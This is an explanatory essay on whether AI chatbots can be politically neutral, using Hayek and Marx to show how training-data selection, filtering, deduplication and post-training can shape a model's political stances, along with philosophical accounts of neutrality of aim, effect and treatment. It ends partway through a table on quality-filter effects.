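# Can AI Be Politically Neutral? How the Choice of Training Data Encodes Ideological Priorities

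## How a language model is made, and why Hayek and Marx are the example

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on an enormous collection of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on these models. Users ask them about taxes, immigration and rent control as readily as about recipes, so people now ask whether chatbots can answer without taking a political side, as they have long asked about newspapers and schools.

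Some people think AI can be politically neutral because a machine has no party membership, vote or income to protect, and it runs the same kind of calculation on every question. Many users seem to assume this when they ask a chatbot for an unbiased opinion. Others object that people choose the text a model is trained on. On this view, a company that trains its model on more of Friedrich Hayek, a defender of free markets, than of Karl Marx, the theorist of communism, has made a political decision, whether or not anyone there saw it that way. Social Science Space's *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias* (2025) extends this argument beyond the choice of texts. Models also learn to copy how people answer questions, which according to the article brings them closer to the beliefs of the people training them, and developers write the instructions that tell a finished chatbot how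 to act.

Both positions rest on assumptions about where a model's answers come from, so it helps to know how a developer builds one.

### From a collection of text to an assistant

A language model learns from a collection of texts called its training corpus. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a passage from the text before it. A token is a word or part of a word. A model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers who use these systems.

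Take the unfinished sentence "Rent control makes housing". The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose "scarcer" gets 0.1 and "cheaper" gets 0.2, with the rest spread over thousands of other words. If the document in the corpus goes on with "scarcer", the training program nudges the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that "scarcer" would get a little more next time. What the program tries to reduce is a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came. At p = 0.1 the penalty is about 2.3, at p = 0.5 about 0.7, and at p = 1 it is zero. Then the exercise moves one word along, and so on to the end of the document. Multiplying the predictions together gives the probability of a whole passage:

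P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it.

Suppose the phrase appears a thousand times in the corpus, 700 times with "scarcer" and 300 times with "cheaper". If p is the probability the model gives "scarcer", the average penalty is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7. The model therefore does best by reproducing the proportions in its texts, whether or not rent control actually makes housing scarcer.

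In a real corpus, the same phrase seldom recurs a thousand times, so the model has to generalise from passages that make similar claims in other words. It also uses context. The likely endings change after "The tenants' union argued that", and a good predictor has to be able to continue the union's leaflet as well as the landlords' one. Barolo's summary is that patterns common in the training data become common in the output and rare ones stay rare. That is a fair first approximation, but being able to imitate both leaflets does not give a model an opinion about rent control. Only experiments can show how far the proportions in a corpus carry over into the opinions a finished chatbot expresses.

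Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given the question "Should the city cap rents?", it may well produce four more questions, as if completing a list of debating topics.

By this point, someone has had to decide what the corpus contains. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents such decisions in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI, in Seattle, published the data for its Olmo 3 models along with the models. Pretraining used up to 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages supplied 76.1 percent of them, academic documents 13.6 percent and computer code 6.9 percent. Most of the rest came from mathematical pages and scientific papers. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04 percent. The team kept only English text and applied quality filters, which are rules or classifiers for judging which texts are good enough to include.

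Besides choosing sources, a developer decides how much of each to use. A source's share of the training text is called its mixture weight. Code made up about 1.5 percent of the text that Ettinger and colleagues gathered but 6.9 percent of what the model trained on, because they used the code about three times and only part of the web pages. To choose the weights, they trained many small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on a set of test tasks.

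Barolo notes that the makers of proprietary models usually disclose the size of the training corpus or its main sources but not its detailed composition, and that even companies that release a model's parameters often withhold its data. Much of what outsiders can establish about training texts and politics therefore comes from a few open projects, including Olmo.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer usually begins by collecting questions with good replies and trains the model to predict the replies, as before. For the question about capping rents, an example reply might set out the arguments on both sides, recommend a cap, or decline to recommend anything. Somebody has to write that reply or choose a program to write it. The next step uses preference judgements, in which a person or another AI system compares two candidate answers, and training makes the preferred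 one more probable and the rejected one less so. Developers may then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a scoring rule rewards the better ones. Written guidance can shape all of these steps, for instance by telling the people who compare answers what to look for. After training, the company can still put a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, in front of every conversation.

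Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the pretraining figure. According to an influential view, described by Laubrock (2026) in *Represented but misread*, a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it the format and style in which to respond. If that is right, the pretraining corpus is the first place to look for the source of a model's politics.

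A dataset's size may be a poor guide to its influence, though. Laubrock had models judge whether texts came from a human or an AI, and added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news texts to otherwise identical post-training data. The models' answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but were reversed on chat messages, while their internal representations of the texts changed little. The task was not political, but the experiment is a reason to take the example answers as seriously as the trillions of tokens before them.

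### Two writers who disagree about nearly everything

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) was an Austrian-born economist who shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 1974. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy needs never exists in one place. A shipper knows which vessel is sailing half empty this week, and a manager knows which machine is idle, but no central office can gather such facts before they go out of date. Prices bring this knowledge together. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people all over the world use less of it without having to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Hayek wanted many people to plan separately, each using the facts they had, and opposed a single authority planning for the whole economy. Private property is consistent with this argument because it leaves decisions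 to the "man on the spot". The essay treats people as individuals with different information, and class plays no part in its argument.

Karl Marx (1818–1883) was a German philosopher and revolutionary. *Wage Labour and Capital*, a set of lectures he gave in 1847 that his collaborator Friedrich Engels revised for an 1891 edition, argues that supply and demand move prices above and below the cost of production, which depends on the labour-time a thing requires. In this account, wages follow the same rule, so they fluctuate around the cost of keeping workers alive, training them and raising the children who will replace them. Workers can leave a particular employer but not the whole class of employers, because that class owns the means of production and workers have only their labour to sell. *Manifesto of the Communist Party*, which Marx and Engels published in 1848, concludes that the working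 class should take power and bring the instruments of production under state control. Marx and Engels summed up their programme as the abolition of private property, by which they meant property in capital. They said they did not want to take away what people needed to live on.

Hayek and Marx are a convenient pair because they wrote about the same subjects. For example, each offers an explanation for low wages in a poor region.

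Hayek's reasoning extends easily to regional wages, though his essay does not discuss them. A wage is a price, and a low one reflects many local facts, such as how far the region is from its customers, how much machinery its firms have and how many people want jobs there. Employers elsewhere can see from it that labour is cheap in the region, and workers can see that they might earn more in another. If wages stay low for decades, someone who reasons this way looks for whatever is stopping people and firms from acting on that information, perhaps a housing shortage in the cities or a licensing rule, and doubts that a ministry in the capital knows enough to set the right wage.

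Marx answered the question more directly. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), he argued that the general movement of wages depends on the "industrial reserve army", the pool of unemployed and half-employed people whose competition holds down the pay of those in work. His example was the poor farming counties of southern England. Between 1849 and 1859, war, railways, factories and mines drew labourers off the land, and the weekly wage in Wiltshire rose from seven shillings to eight. The farmers responded by bringing in machinery, and soon there were too many labourers again. On this account, wages in a poor region are low because employers can keep recreating the surplus of workers, and wages will stay low as long as employers own the machines.

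A follower of Hayek could accept every fact in the Wiltshire story. Labour became scarce, its price rose, and farmers economised on it, just as the users of tin economise on tin. The follower would still dispute what the episode is an example of. Some of that dispute can be tested, for instance by checking whether wages in such regions recover once it becomes easier to move away. But the two accounts also point to different remedies, and a chatbot that answers in three sentences will probably have room for only one.

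In the phrase "more Hayek than Marx", the names stand for all the writing that discusses or uses each author's ideas. The first volume of *Capital* has a few hundred thousand words, roughly one part in ten million of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, so adding or removing a single copy would have little effect. If a model does reason like one author or the other, the more likely cause is the far larger body of textbooks, news articles, blog posts and forum arguments in which other people repeat, dispute or unknowingly borrow their ideas.

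### Stance, lean, and what counts as left

To say that a model takes after Hayek or Marx, we need a way to describe its politics. A stance is a consistent tendency to support or oppose a policy or claim. Consistency matters because a model can answer the same question differently on different tries. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, account for this by putting each policy statement to a model many times in different wordings and scoring the result from −1 (steady opposition) to 1 (steady support). A score near zero means that the model wavers between agreeing and disagreeing, not that it gives a balanced answer. Ceron and colleagues prefer "stance" to "bias" because people tend to hear "bias" as a fault that needs correcting.

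Political lean is the overall direction of a model's stances on a stated political spectrum, usually left to right. This summary loses information. A model with strong stances in favour of both a larger welfare state and tougher policing could score near the middle of a left–right scale and so show hardly any lean. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the axis simplifies, and they add that the centre is itself an ideology, so a model that lands there still has a political position.

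What counts as left or right also depends on the country and the period. One of the policy areas in their study is "liberal economic policy". Most Europeans would place this on the right, since it means free markets, but many Americans use "liberal" to mean left-wing. The *Manifesto* lists ten measures for advanced countries, including a graduated income tax, free schooling for all children and an end to child labour in factories. Conservative parties in much of Europe now take these three for granted, though the list also includes abolishing inheritance, which is as radical now as it was in 1848. Some ideas from the right have also found support on the left. Hayek recalled that when the economist Ludwig von Mises first argued, around 1920, that a complex economy could not do without prices, the response was "a howl of derision". By 1945 Hayek could quote Leon Trotsky, a leader of the Russian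 Revolution, in support of the same point.

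## Whether political neutrality is possible in principle

If even the centre of the political spectrum is a position, a developer who promises a neutral chatbot has to explain what "neutral" means. Political philosophers have argued for decades about what neutrality means for governments, and whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' conceptions of the good, that is, their ideas of what makes a life worth living. As Arneson (2003) explains in *Liberal neutrality on the good*, supporters see this neutrality as an extension of religious tolerance. They think a state that doesn't take sides between churches shouldn't take sides between other ways of life.

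Gaus complains in *Liberal Neutrality* that most political philosophers seem to know whether they are for or against neutrality, but there is considerable confusion about what it is. Some of the confusion comes from using the same word for what a government intends, what it does and what happens as a result. These distinctions are also useful for AI, where the question is neutrality between political views rather than between ways of life.

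### Aim, effect and treatment

Neutrality of aim means not intending to favour any political view. In *Political Liberalism* (2005, first published in 1993), Rawls considers the requirement that a state do nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine". A comprehensive doctrine is someone's overall view of life and of right and wrong.

Neutrality of effect is more demanding, since it means leaving no view better or worse off. Rawls thought no government could achieve this in practice. Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher, explained in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989) why a liberal state in particular will fail at it. When people are free to speak, associate and leave, dull or unpopular ways of life lose members, whatever legislators intended.

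Patten (2012), in an article also called *Liberal Neutrality*, finds fault with both ideas. Neutrality of aim counts too many policies as neutral. For example, legislators with no opinion on whether a religion is true might make it the official one because most citizens belong to it and will respect the government more. They do not aim to help the religion, yet few people would call the policy neutral. Under neutrality of effect, almost no policy would count as neutral, because nearly every law helps some people's way of life more than others'.

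Patten instead looks at the policy itself. Neutrality of treatment means applying the same rule or standard to every view, whatever the results. (Patten's own wording is that policies should be "equally accommodating" of rival conceptions of the good.) Suppose a council opens a field to any team sport. The town has enough softball players for a game every week, but too few cricketers to make up two teams. The softball players get far more out of the field, but Patten thinks the council has treated both groups neutrally because everyone has the same right to use it.

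A state can pursue neutrality in several ways. It can stay out of a matter, as when it separates church and government. It can provide things that people of nearly any outlook need, such as a fire service. Or it can support each group's interests, for example by building both a skating rink and a skateboard park. A chatbot could similarly decline every political request, stick to facts such as how to register to vote, or write a speech for whichever side asks.

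Abstaining is not always possible. In a later book, *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Kymlicka pointed out that a state can do without an official church but has to run its schools in some language. AI developers face a version of this problem. The Olmo 3 team kept only English text, and a different selection would have favoured speakers of another language or group of languages.

A chatbot can be neutral in one sense but not in another. Suppose a city is debating a rent cap, and 500 tenants who want the cap and 100 landlords who oppose it each ask a chatbot to draft a letter to the council. The company that runs the chatbot wants subscribers and does not care about rents, so its aim is neutral. Its rule is to write a good letter for anyone who asks, so its treatment is neutral too. But the council receives 500 letters for the cap and 100 against, so the effect is probably not neutral.

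If the company tries to correct this by writing only 100 letters for each side, the piles are equal, but it has turned away 400 people because of the side they were on. Or suppose a property firm threatens to sue over harsh letters, and the company avoids legal fees by having the chatbot refuse to criticise landlords while still criticising tenants. The company's aim is still neutral, since nobody there has an opinion on the cap, but it is plainly not treating the two sides neutrally.

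### Five arguments for impossibility

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that AI cannot be politically neutral. It defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. That could mean any of the three senses, so it matters which one each of the paper's arguments applies to.

One argument is that political neutrality is paradoxical because the idea itself affirms values such as tolerance and civility, and so ranks some viewpoints above others. The legal scholar Michael Perry made a similar point, which Iwasa (2010) takes up in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*. On this view, anyone who defends neutral politics is defending one kind of politics against competitors, such as theocratic and Stalinist politics, and cannot do so from a neutral position.

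Perry is right about that, but Patten's version of neutrality doesn't need a neutral justification. The United States might stay neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway because it wants to keep Sweden's friendship. That reason isn't neutral, but the United States is still neutral between Denmark and Norway. Similarly, a company could treat followers of Hayek and of Marx alike because it believes in tolerance, or because it wants both as customers.

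Patten calls neutrality of this kind "downstream" of other values, so it has limits. It does not cover views that would deny other people the chance to live by their own. Someone who demands neutral treatment for such a view is asking for a protection that the view would take from others. Fisher and colleagues concede something close to this near the end of their paper. Neutrality of justification asks that the reasons for a policy not depend on one way of life being better than another, and they allow that it may be possible for those who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance. The paradox therefore rules out neutrality that extends to every view, but it does not rule out any of the three senses of neutrality within a limited range of views. Somebody has to set the limits of that range, and people will disagree about where they belong.

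They next argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are also political. Iwasa gives a small proof of a related claim. Suppose people want different amounts of some good from the state. A wants −4 and B wants 6, so the state can choose 1, which is 5 away from each. Then C arrives and wants exactly 1. The state's choice now matches what C wants but is still 5 away from what A and B want, and no number is equally far from all three. With millions of citizens, an equidistant policy almost certainly does not exist.

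Iwasa adds that the state could get closer to neutrality by supplying an absurd amount that nobody wants, such as 1,000. The distances would then be 1,004, 994 and 999, which are nearly equal in proportion. But the gap between the largest and the smallest doubles, from 5 to 10, so the policy is closer to neutral only if the distances are compared by ratio. It would also be strange to aim for a policy that disappoints everyone about equally.

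This argument works against a chatbot designed to be neutral by giving moderate opinions. If a user asks how fast rents should be allowed to rise and the chatbot answers 3 percent a year, it has sided with the people who want that limit. But neutrality of treatment does not require a chatbot to recommend a figure. It could set out the cases for a strict cap, a loose cap and no cap, applying the same standard of evidence to each.

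Fisher and colleagues argue that saying nothing does not solve the problem either, because inaction favours the stronger side. They cite writers who argue that neutrality has made racism in the United States worse and often benefits the stronger country in a war. Iwasa quotes a similar story by the philosopher Alan Montefiore, in which two quarrelling children each ask their father for support. He knows that if he stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win. That child will also win if he helps both equally.

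Joseph Raz, a leading critic of liberal neutrality, discussed this story in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On Iwasa's account, Raz thought that the father who stays out may well be neutral, but that he is being unfair to the weaker child. If so, the story is a reason to think that neutrality is sometimes wrong, but not that it is impossible.

Raz had a harder case, about a war between Ethiopia and Somalia in which Uruguay trades with neither side. Suppose Uruguay could sell them something that both armies find useful but only one is short of. By ordinary standards, Uruguay would break its neutrality if it started selling after the fighting began. But if failing to help counts as hindering, Uruguay is already hindering the country with the shortage. The answer depends on the baseline, meaning the situation against which we measure help and harm. Raz held that there are always several baselines,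 which give conflicting answers, and no rational grounds for preferring one. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that both countries went to war with rational expectations about who would supply them, and that these expectations set the baseline. Iwasa answers that expectations can differ even in the same circumstances, because people make different assumptions.

The same difficulty applies to chatbots. Suppose a chatbot refuses to draft any letter about rent control. The refusal changes nothing compared with a world that has no chatbots. But if landlords can afford to pay someone else to write their letters, it hurts tenants more than landlords compared with a world in which the chatbot helps everyone. I know of no fact about the chatbot that determines which comparison is right.

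The rule against writing letters for anybody is the same for both sides, whichever comparison we choose. The argument from inaction is therefore a strong argument against neutrality of effect, but it does not refute neutrality of treatment.

Fisher and colleagues also argue that nobody can fully check whether a decision-maker is neutral, because outcomes are uncertain and intentions are hidden. This does not make neutrality impossible. A coin can be fair even if nobody has tossed it often enough to be sure. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief by several of the same researchers, claims only that intent and impact are hard to measure.

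A company's motives are hard to measure because they may be unclear even to its own staff, and a chatbot's influence on public opinion is hard to separate from that of everything else people read and hear. Treatment is easier to check because it concerns what the chatbot does. A tester can send the tenants' request and the landlords' request many times each and compare the letters.

Neutrality of treatment has its own weakness, because testers still need a measure to compare the help a chatbot gives. Patten's example is a philanthropist who gives two projects equal sums of money, rather than the sums that would make them equally successful. Equal inputs are easy to identify when the input is money, but a chatbot's help has no such unit. Two 300-word letters may differ greatly in quality, and if the testers judge quality by how many councillors each letter persuades, they are measuring effects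 again. Patten accepts that the whole idea depends on finding a measure of inputs that does not reduce to a measure of outputs.

The remaining argument is that the people who write the training texts and judge the answers can pass their political views on to the model, often unintentionally and sometimes by design. Stanford HAI concludes that nobody can build an AI model without biased human input.

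Even if training data is biased, a model trained on it need not behave in an equally biased way. A referee who grew up supporting one club can learn to call fouls the same way for both teams. Only experiments can show how far a model can learn to do the same. Fisher and colleagues describe the complete removal of bias as an unsolved research challenge, which is a weaker claim than saying it is impossible. Neutrality of aim is still possible, since a developer can sincerely try to build an impartial model and fail. Biased data does put neutrality of treatment at risk, because a model trained on far more of one side's arguments may write a better letter for that side, even when its instructions are the same for both.

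Fisher and colleagues add that a model's answers vary by chance, so it could be neutral on average but biased in a particular reply. For example, if a chatbot argued for the rent cap in half of its replies and against it in the other half, it would be balanced on average, but every user would get a one-sided answer.

### More and less neutral

Fisher and colleagues call neutrality impossible but propose eight ways for developers to approximate it, quoting Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree."

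Raz is an awkward source of support for them. Iwasa reads *The Morality of Freedom* as an argument that a state can neither achieve neutrality nor even approximate it. Raz also did not want a neutral state. His former student Steven Wall recounts in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* that Raz combined liberalism with perfectionism, the view that a state should actively promote the good of its people.

Still, Raz's remark is compatible with his scepticism. Neutrality can come in degrees even if nobody knows which of two policies is more neutral because people can't agree on a baseline. That is a serious obstacle for neutrality of effect, but it matters less for neutrality of treatment, because testers can compare how a chatbot handles each side.

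Suppose researchers send two chatbots 100 requests from the left and 100 matching requests from the right. The first chatbot helps fully with 97 of the left's requests and 93 of the right's, while the second helps fully with 97 and 41. The gap is 4 requests for the first and 56 for the second, a difference that a right-wing user would quickly notice. Neither chatbot is perfectly neutral, but it does not follow that all AI is equally partisan, and that claim is false. It is also convenient for developers, since someone who thinks every choice is equally partisan has no reason to avoid favouring their own side.

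### Whether neutrality is desirable

Someone could accept that a chatbot can be fairly neutral and still not want it to be. Fisher and colleagues give reasons for and against neutrality.

Fisher and colleagues support neutrality by citing people's autonomy and the difficulty of knowing which viewpoint is best when people can reasonably disagree. A chatbot that offers only the Marxist explanation of Wiltshire's wages, or only the Hayekian one, has settled for the user a question that informed people still dispute. Fisher and colleagues also compare chatbots with news media, universities and governments, which serve the public as a whole. Such institutions have a practical reason to be neutral, because people who expect their views to be treated unfairly are less likely to trust them.

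Patten argues for neutrality on grounds of fairness. If a council taxes everyone to build an expensive lacrosse stadium and builds nothing for residents with other interests, it takes money those residents could have used to live as they wish and denies them what Patten calls a fair opportunity for self-determination. The argument depends heavily on the council's power to tax, and Patten says governments have a reason to be neutral that does not apply in the same way to individuals.

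An AI company is somewhere in between. It cannot tax anyone, and a user who dislikes its chatbot can try another. How far Patten's argument applies depends on whether the alternatives are different. Fisher and colleagues (2025) found that most models leaned the same way and that a few large companies held much of the industry's power.

The case against neutrality is clearest for basic rights. In his 1858 debates with Abraham Lincoln, Senator Stephen Douglas argued that the national government should take no side on whether slavery was wrong, since Americans disagreed about it. In *Political Liberalism* (1994), a review of Rawls's book of the same name, Michael Sandel asks how Rawls's theory can reject Douglas's position and oppose slavery without relying on a comprehensive moral view. Patten would answer that neutrality does not extend to views that deny other people's self-determination,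 which slavery denies completely.

A chatbot can make a smaller version of Douglas's mistake. Fisher and colleagues turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 48 questions that they had decided a chatbot should answer directly. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 64.6 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, presented several viewpoints in 68.8 percent of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7 percent. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own, and the human check covered only 15 outputs per set of questions, with 75 percent agreement. The researchers also acknowledge that their choice of the right kind of answer was subjective. Any developer has to make a similar choice, because someone must decide which questions are open before a chatbot can give balanced answers to them.

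Fisher and colleagues also warn that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a developer who wants to represent them equally may have to include misinformation. This is a good objection to neutrality of effect and to any rule that creates false balance by giving each side equal space. It is a weaker objection to neutrality of treatment, because a chatbot that demands the same evidence for every claim will reject more claims from whichever side gets more wrong. That side will probably call the chatbot biased, and the argument will then be about whether the standard of evidence was fair.

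Finally, developers have a right to speak. Fisher and colleagues point out that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies as well as individuals, and that the Supreme Court treated content moderation as protected speech in a 2024 case about online platforms. This is mainly an objection to governments forcing companies to be neutral, since a company could still choose to keep its chatbot from giving opinions.

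### Does neutrality protect the status quo?

Some critics object to neutrality of treatment because they think that treating two sides alike keeps them unequal if they started out unequal. Patten takes the objection seriously and illustrates it with a bystander who claims not to be taking sides while a bully beats up a weaker person.

These critics can draw on Marx's account of wages, in which a worker who owns no means of production is at a disadvantage even when bargaining under the same rules as the employer. Rules that apply regardless of who owns what tend to leave ownership as it is. Iwasa similarly argues that a government that tries to be neutral by doing as little as possible has adopted the libertarians' programme. Even stating a fact can seem to favour the present arrangement. Fisher and colleagues note that when a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools, a chatbot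 that replies with the current share may appear to endorse it.

Patten replies that if neutrality meant making every way of life equally successful, the council with the sports field would have to build up cricket until it matched softball, or hold softball back. He thinks most people would not accuse the council of taking sides for doing neither. In Patten's view, people with a fair share of resources are responsible for their own tastes and convictions, and cannot complain of unfairness merely because few others share them.

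The condition about fair shares allows a liberal who supports neutral treatment to also support redistribution and laws against discrimination, on the grounds that justice requires them. Neutrality does not require anyone to ignore the bully either, because a rule against hitting people applies equally to the strong and the weak, even though the weak benefit from it more.

Patten admits that this is not a decisive proof. It depends on the view that fairness concerns the resources people have rather than how well their lives turn out, and some philosophers reject that view. DeVries (2020) raises a different objection, that states cannot avoid giving some ways of life advantages over others and that the usual methods of evening out those advantages fail to respect citizens as equals.

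The liberal reply also has a problem when applied to a chatbot that discusses economics, because it assumes that we can say what a fair starting point is, and followers of Hayek and Marx disagree about this. Hayek's followers regard private ownership of capital as part of a fair set of rules, while Marx's followers regard it as an unfair advantage. Even if a chatbot explains both positions with equal care, a Marxist can object that doing so favors the owners of capital. We cannot answer that objection by defining neutrality unless we first take a position on property.

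## Whether selecting training texts is a political act

Engineers choose most training texts by writing rules about spam, page length and repetition, and running them over more pages than anyone could read. Their main aim is usually a model that does better at maths, code and exam questions. Little of the work resembles an editor choosing between authors, which is what people who call the choice political often picture. Each rule can still change the political content of the corpus, even if nobody involved was thinking about politics.

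### What a developer can get hold of

Crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, can collect only texts that are online. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of 156 billion tokens that Google researchers had filtered from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. About 51 percent of the sampled pages were on servers in the United States. India had 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03 percent, though both have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a rough guide to where authors are, since an Indian newspaper may rent server space in Virginia. Still, a model trained on such pages will probably learn mostly from the American debate about health care, in which a tax-funded national health service is a left-wing idea, even though British Conservatives support one.

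Copyright narrows the choice further. Marx died in 1883, and the books he published are in the public domain. Hayek died in 1992, and copyright in Britain and the European Union lasts for seventy years after the author's death, so his estate and publishers keep their rights there until the end of 2062. In the United States, the term for older works depends on their publication date and whether the copyright was renewed, so some of his writing may be free to use and some not. A cautious company that used only public-domain books would get a great deal of Marx and very little Hayek, for legal rather than political reasons.

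Translations have their own copyright, so the 1887 English translation of Marx's *Capital* is free to use, but more recent ones are not. In 2014 Lawrence & Wishart, a left-wing London publisher, had the Marxists Internet Archive take down its edition of Marx and Engels's collected works.

In at least one experiment, availability determined the choice of training texts. In *Propaganda is All You Need*, Kronlund-Drouault (2024) disputes the common belief that chatbots are "apolitical" and describes training models on Marxist texts to see what would change. According to a footnote, Marxist texts were used because many good ones were available for free.

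Copyright restrains only the developers who respect it. The Pile, a well-known open collection, included books that apparently came from a torrent of pirated e-books. Since a model learns an author's ideas mostly from what other people write about them, access to recent articles and blogs probably matters more than access to the author's own works. Nearly all of those articles and blogs are under copyright, so access to them depends largely on whether publishers allow crawlers to collect them.

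Many publishers now refuse to let AI developers scrape their sites. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish models, quotes a notice in which the media company Ringier Axel Springer Polska reserves the right to decide whether anyone may scrape its site to train AI. Other sites refuse through robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may fetch. Ettinger and colleagues obeyed these files when they collected academic papers for Olmo 3 and did not bypass paywalls. If the newspapers that refuse lean one way politically more often than those that don't, the corpus will lean the other way. Parties and think tanks have less reason to refuse because they publish to persuade.

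Blocking AI crawlers does not keep all of a site's text out of a training corpus. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) describes a version of a web corpus without the sites that block them. It still contained some *New York Times* text, because other sites had quoted it. One passage, from a billionaire's article calling for more protection of wild places, came in through the British site Unilad. If a newspaper opts out, the corpus may therefore still contain the parts of it that other people chose to quote.

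### Blocklists and duplicates

Most of what a crawler collects never reaches the model. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 38.8 billion after removing spam, adult sites, non-English pages, and pages that were too short, too long, or full of symbols or repetition.

The makers of C4 used a cruder method to remove offensive material, dropping every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. This removed about 30 million pages. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of these pages by subject into 50 clusters. Only 31 percent of the pages were in largely sexual clusters. Other clusters were about medicine, science, law or politics. Of the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear on a removed page, and the removed pages included legislative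 discussions of same-sex marriage.

They also estimated the dialect of each page. The list removed 42 percent of the pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in white-aligned English. The dialect labels are rough because they come from a program trained on tweets matched with census data, but the gap is very large.

It is hard to say which way a list of banned words pushes a model's politics. The list can remove pages by both opponents and supporters of same-sex marriage, so the balance between them may hardly change. But the model will have been trained on less text about the subject and will probably discuss it less well. It is also unclear whether the list treats people neutrally, because that depends on its purpose. A ban on pages containing certain words applies to everyone alike, but if the aim is to remove obscene pages,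 the list does this badly, and much worse for some groups than for others.

Dodge and colleagues advised against word lists. Some more recent corpora block whole sites by address instead. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) combined existing lists into one of 4.6 million domains and found that common lists wrongly include popular blogging platforms. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) reused a list that schools normally use to control internet access. That list includes several social networks because some of their users post adult material. Blocking blogs and social networks also removes political writing by people who don't have a newspaper column.

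Developers then remove duplicates. Ettinger and colleagues cut 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion this way. This step changes how much weight each text gets, although its criterion, whether two texts are the same or nearly the same, sounds apolitical. People copy what they like or are paid to print, so a text appears in an uncleaned corpus roughly as often as someone thought it worth repeating. Once the copies are removed, a column that ran in 150 local papers counts the same as a blog post that nobody shared.

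Some developers remove duplicate documents but still give more weight to those that were widely copied. *K2-V2* (2025) uses the number of copies to decide how often the model should see each web document. A document with two to five copies counts three times, one with 101 to 1,000 copies counts eight times, and one with more than 1,000 counts ten times. A syndicated column with several hundred copies therefore gets eight times the weight of a blog post that appears once. The developers chose these numbers by rule of thumb and small experiments, presumably without considering which columnists would benefit.

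### What counts as good writing

A quality filter scores the remaining pages. The best-documented early example is the filter for OpenAI's GPT-3, which Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt from its published description for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). The filter is a classifier trained to tell good examples from random web pages, and it gives each new page a probability of belonging with the good ones. The good examples were Wikipedia, books and pages that had received at least three upvotes on the forum site Reddit. The votes that selected those pages came from a site where, in 2016, 43 percent of users identified as liberal and 19 percent as conservative.

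Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, and articles that used "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. Newspapers from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban places scored higher, but each of these effects was modest, and the demographic factors together explained only about 14 percent of the variation between schools.

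An appendix adds each county's 2016 vote to the analysis. With other factors equal, a Republican vote share 10 points higher went with a quality score about 1.1 points lower. Gururangan and colleagues left this out of their main analysis because Republican voting and rural living are so closely linked that their effects are hard to separate statistically, and because they thought wealth and geography explained students' writing better than their parents' votes did. That explanation seems right, but if writing from Republican counties tends to score lower for any reason, a filter with a cut-off will keep less of it. It is unclear whether this result about school newspapers also holds for political argument by adults.

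The filters in current open corpora use different examples of good writing. FineWeb-Edu's filter imitates the ratings that Meta's Llama 3 gave to pages for their educational value. DCLM-fasttext selects text that resembles a reference set of mostly conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4, along with explanations from a Reddit forum. Olmo 3's filter follows DCLM's choice of examples and adds more chatbot conversations. "High quality" used to mean roughly "like Wikipedia or a book", but in these corpora it means something closer to "like a chatbot's answer".

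*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) measures how the first two of these filters change a cleaned web corpus. It uses a classifier to label each page by topic and format, then compares the share of pages in each category before and after filtering.

| Share of the text, in percent | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics (topic) | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
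| Finance and business (topic) | 7.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Editorials, essays and similar | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |

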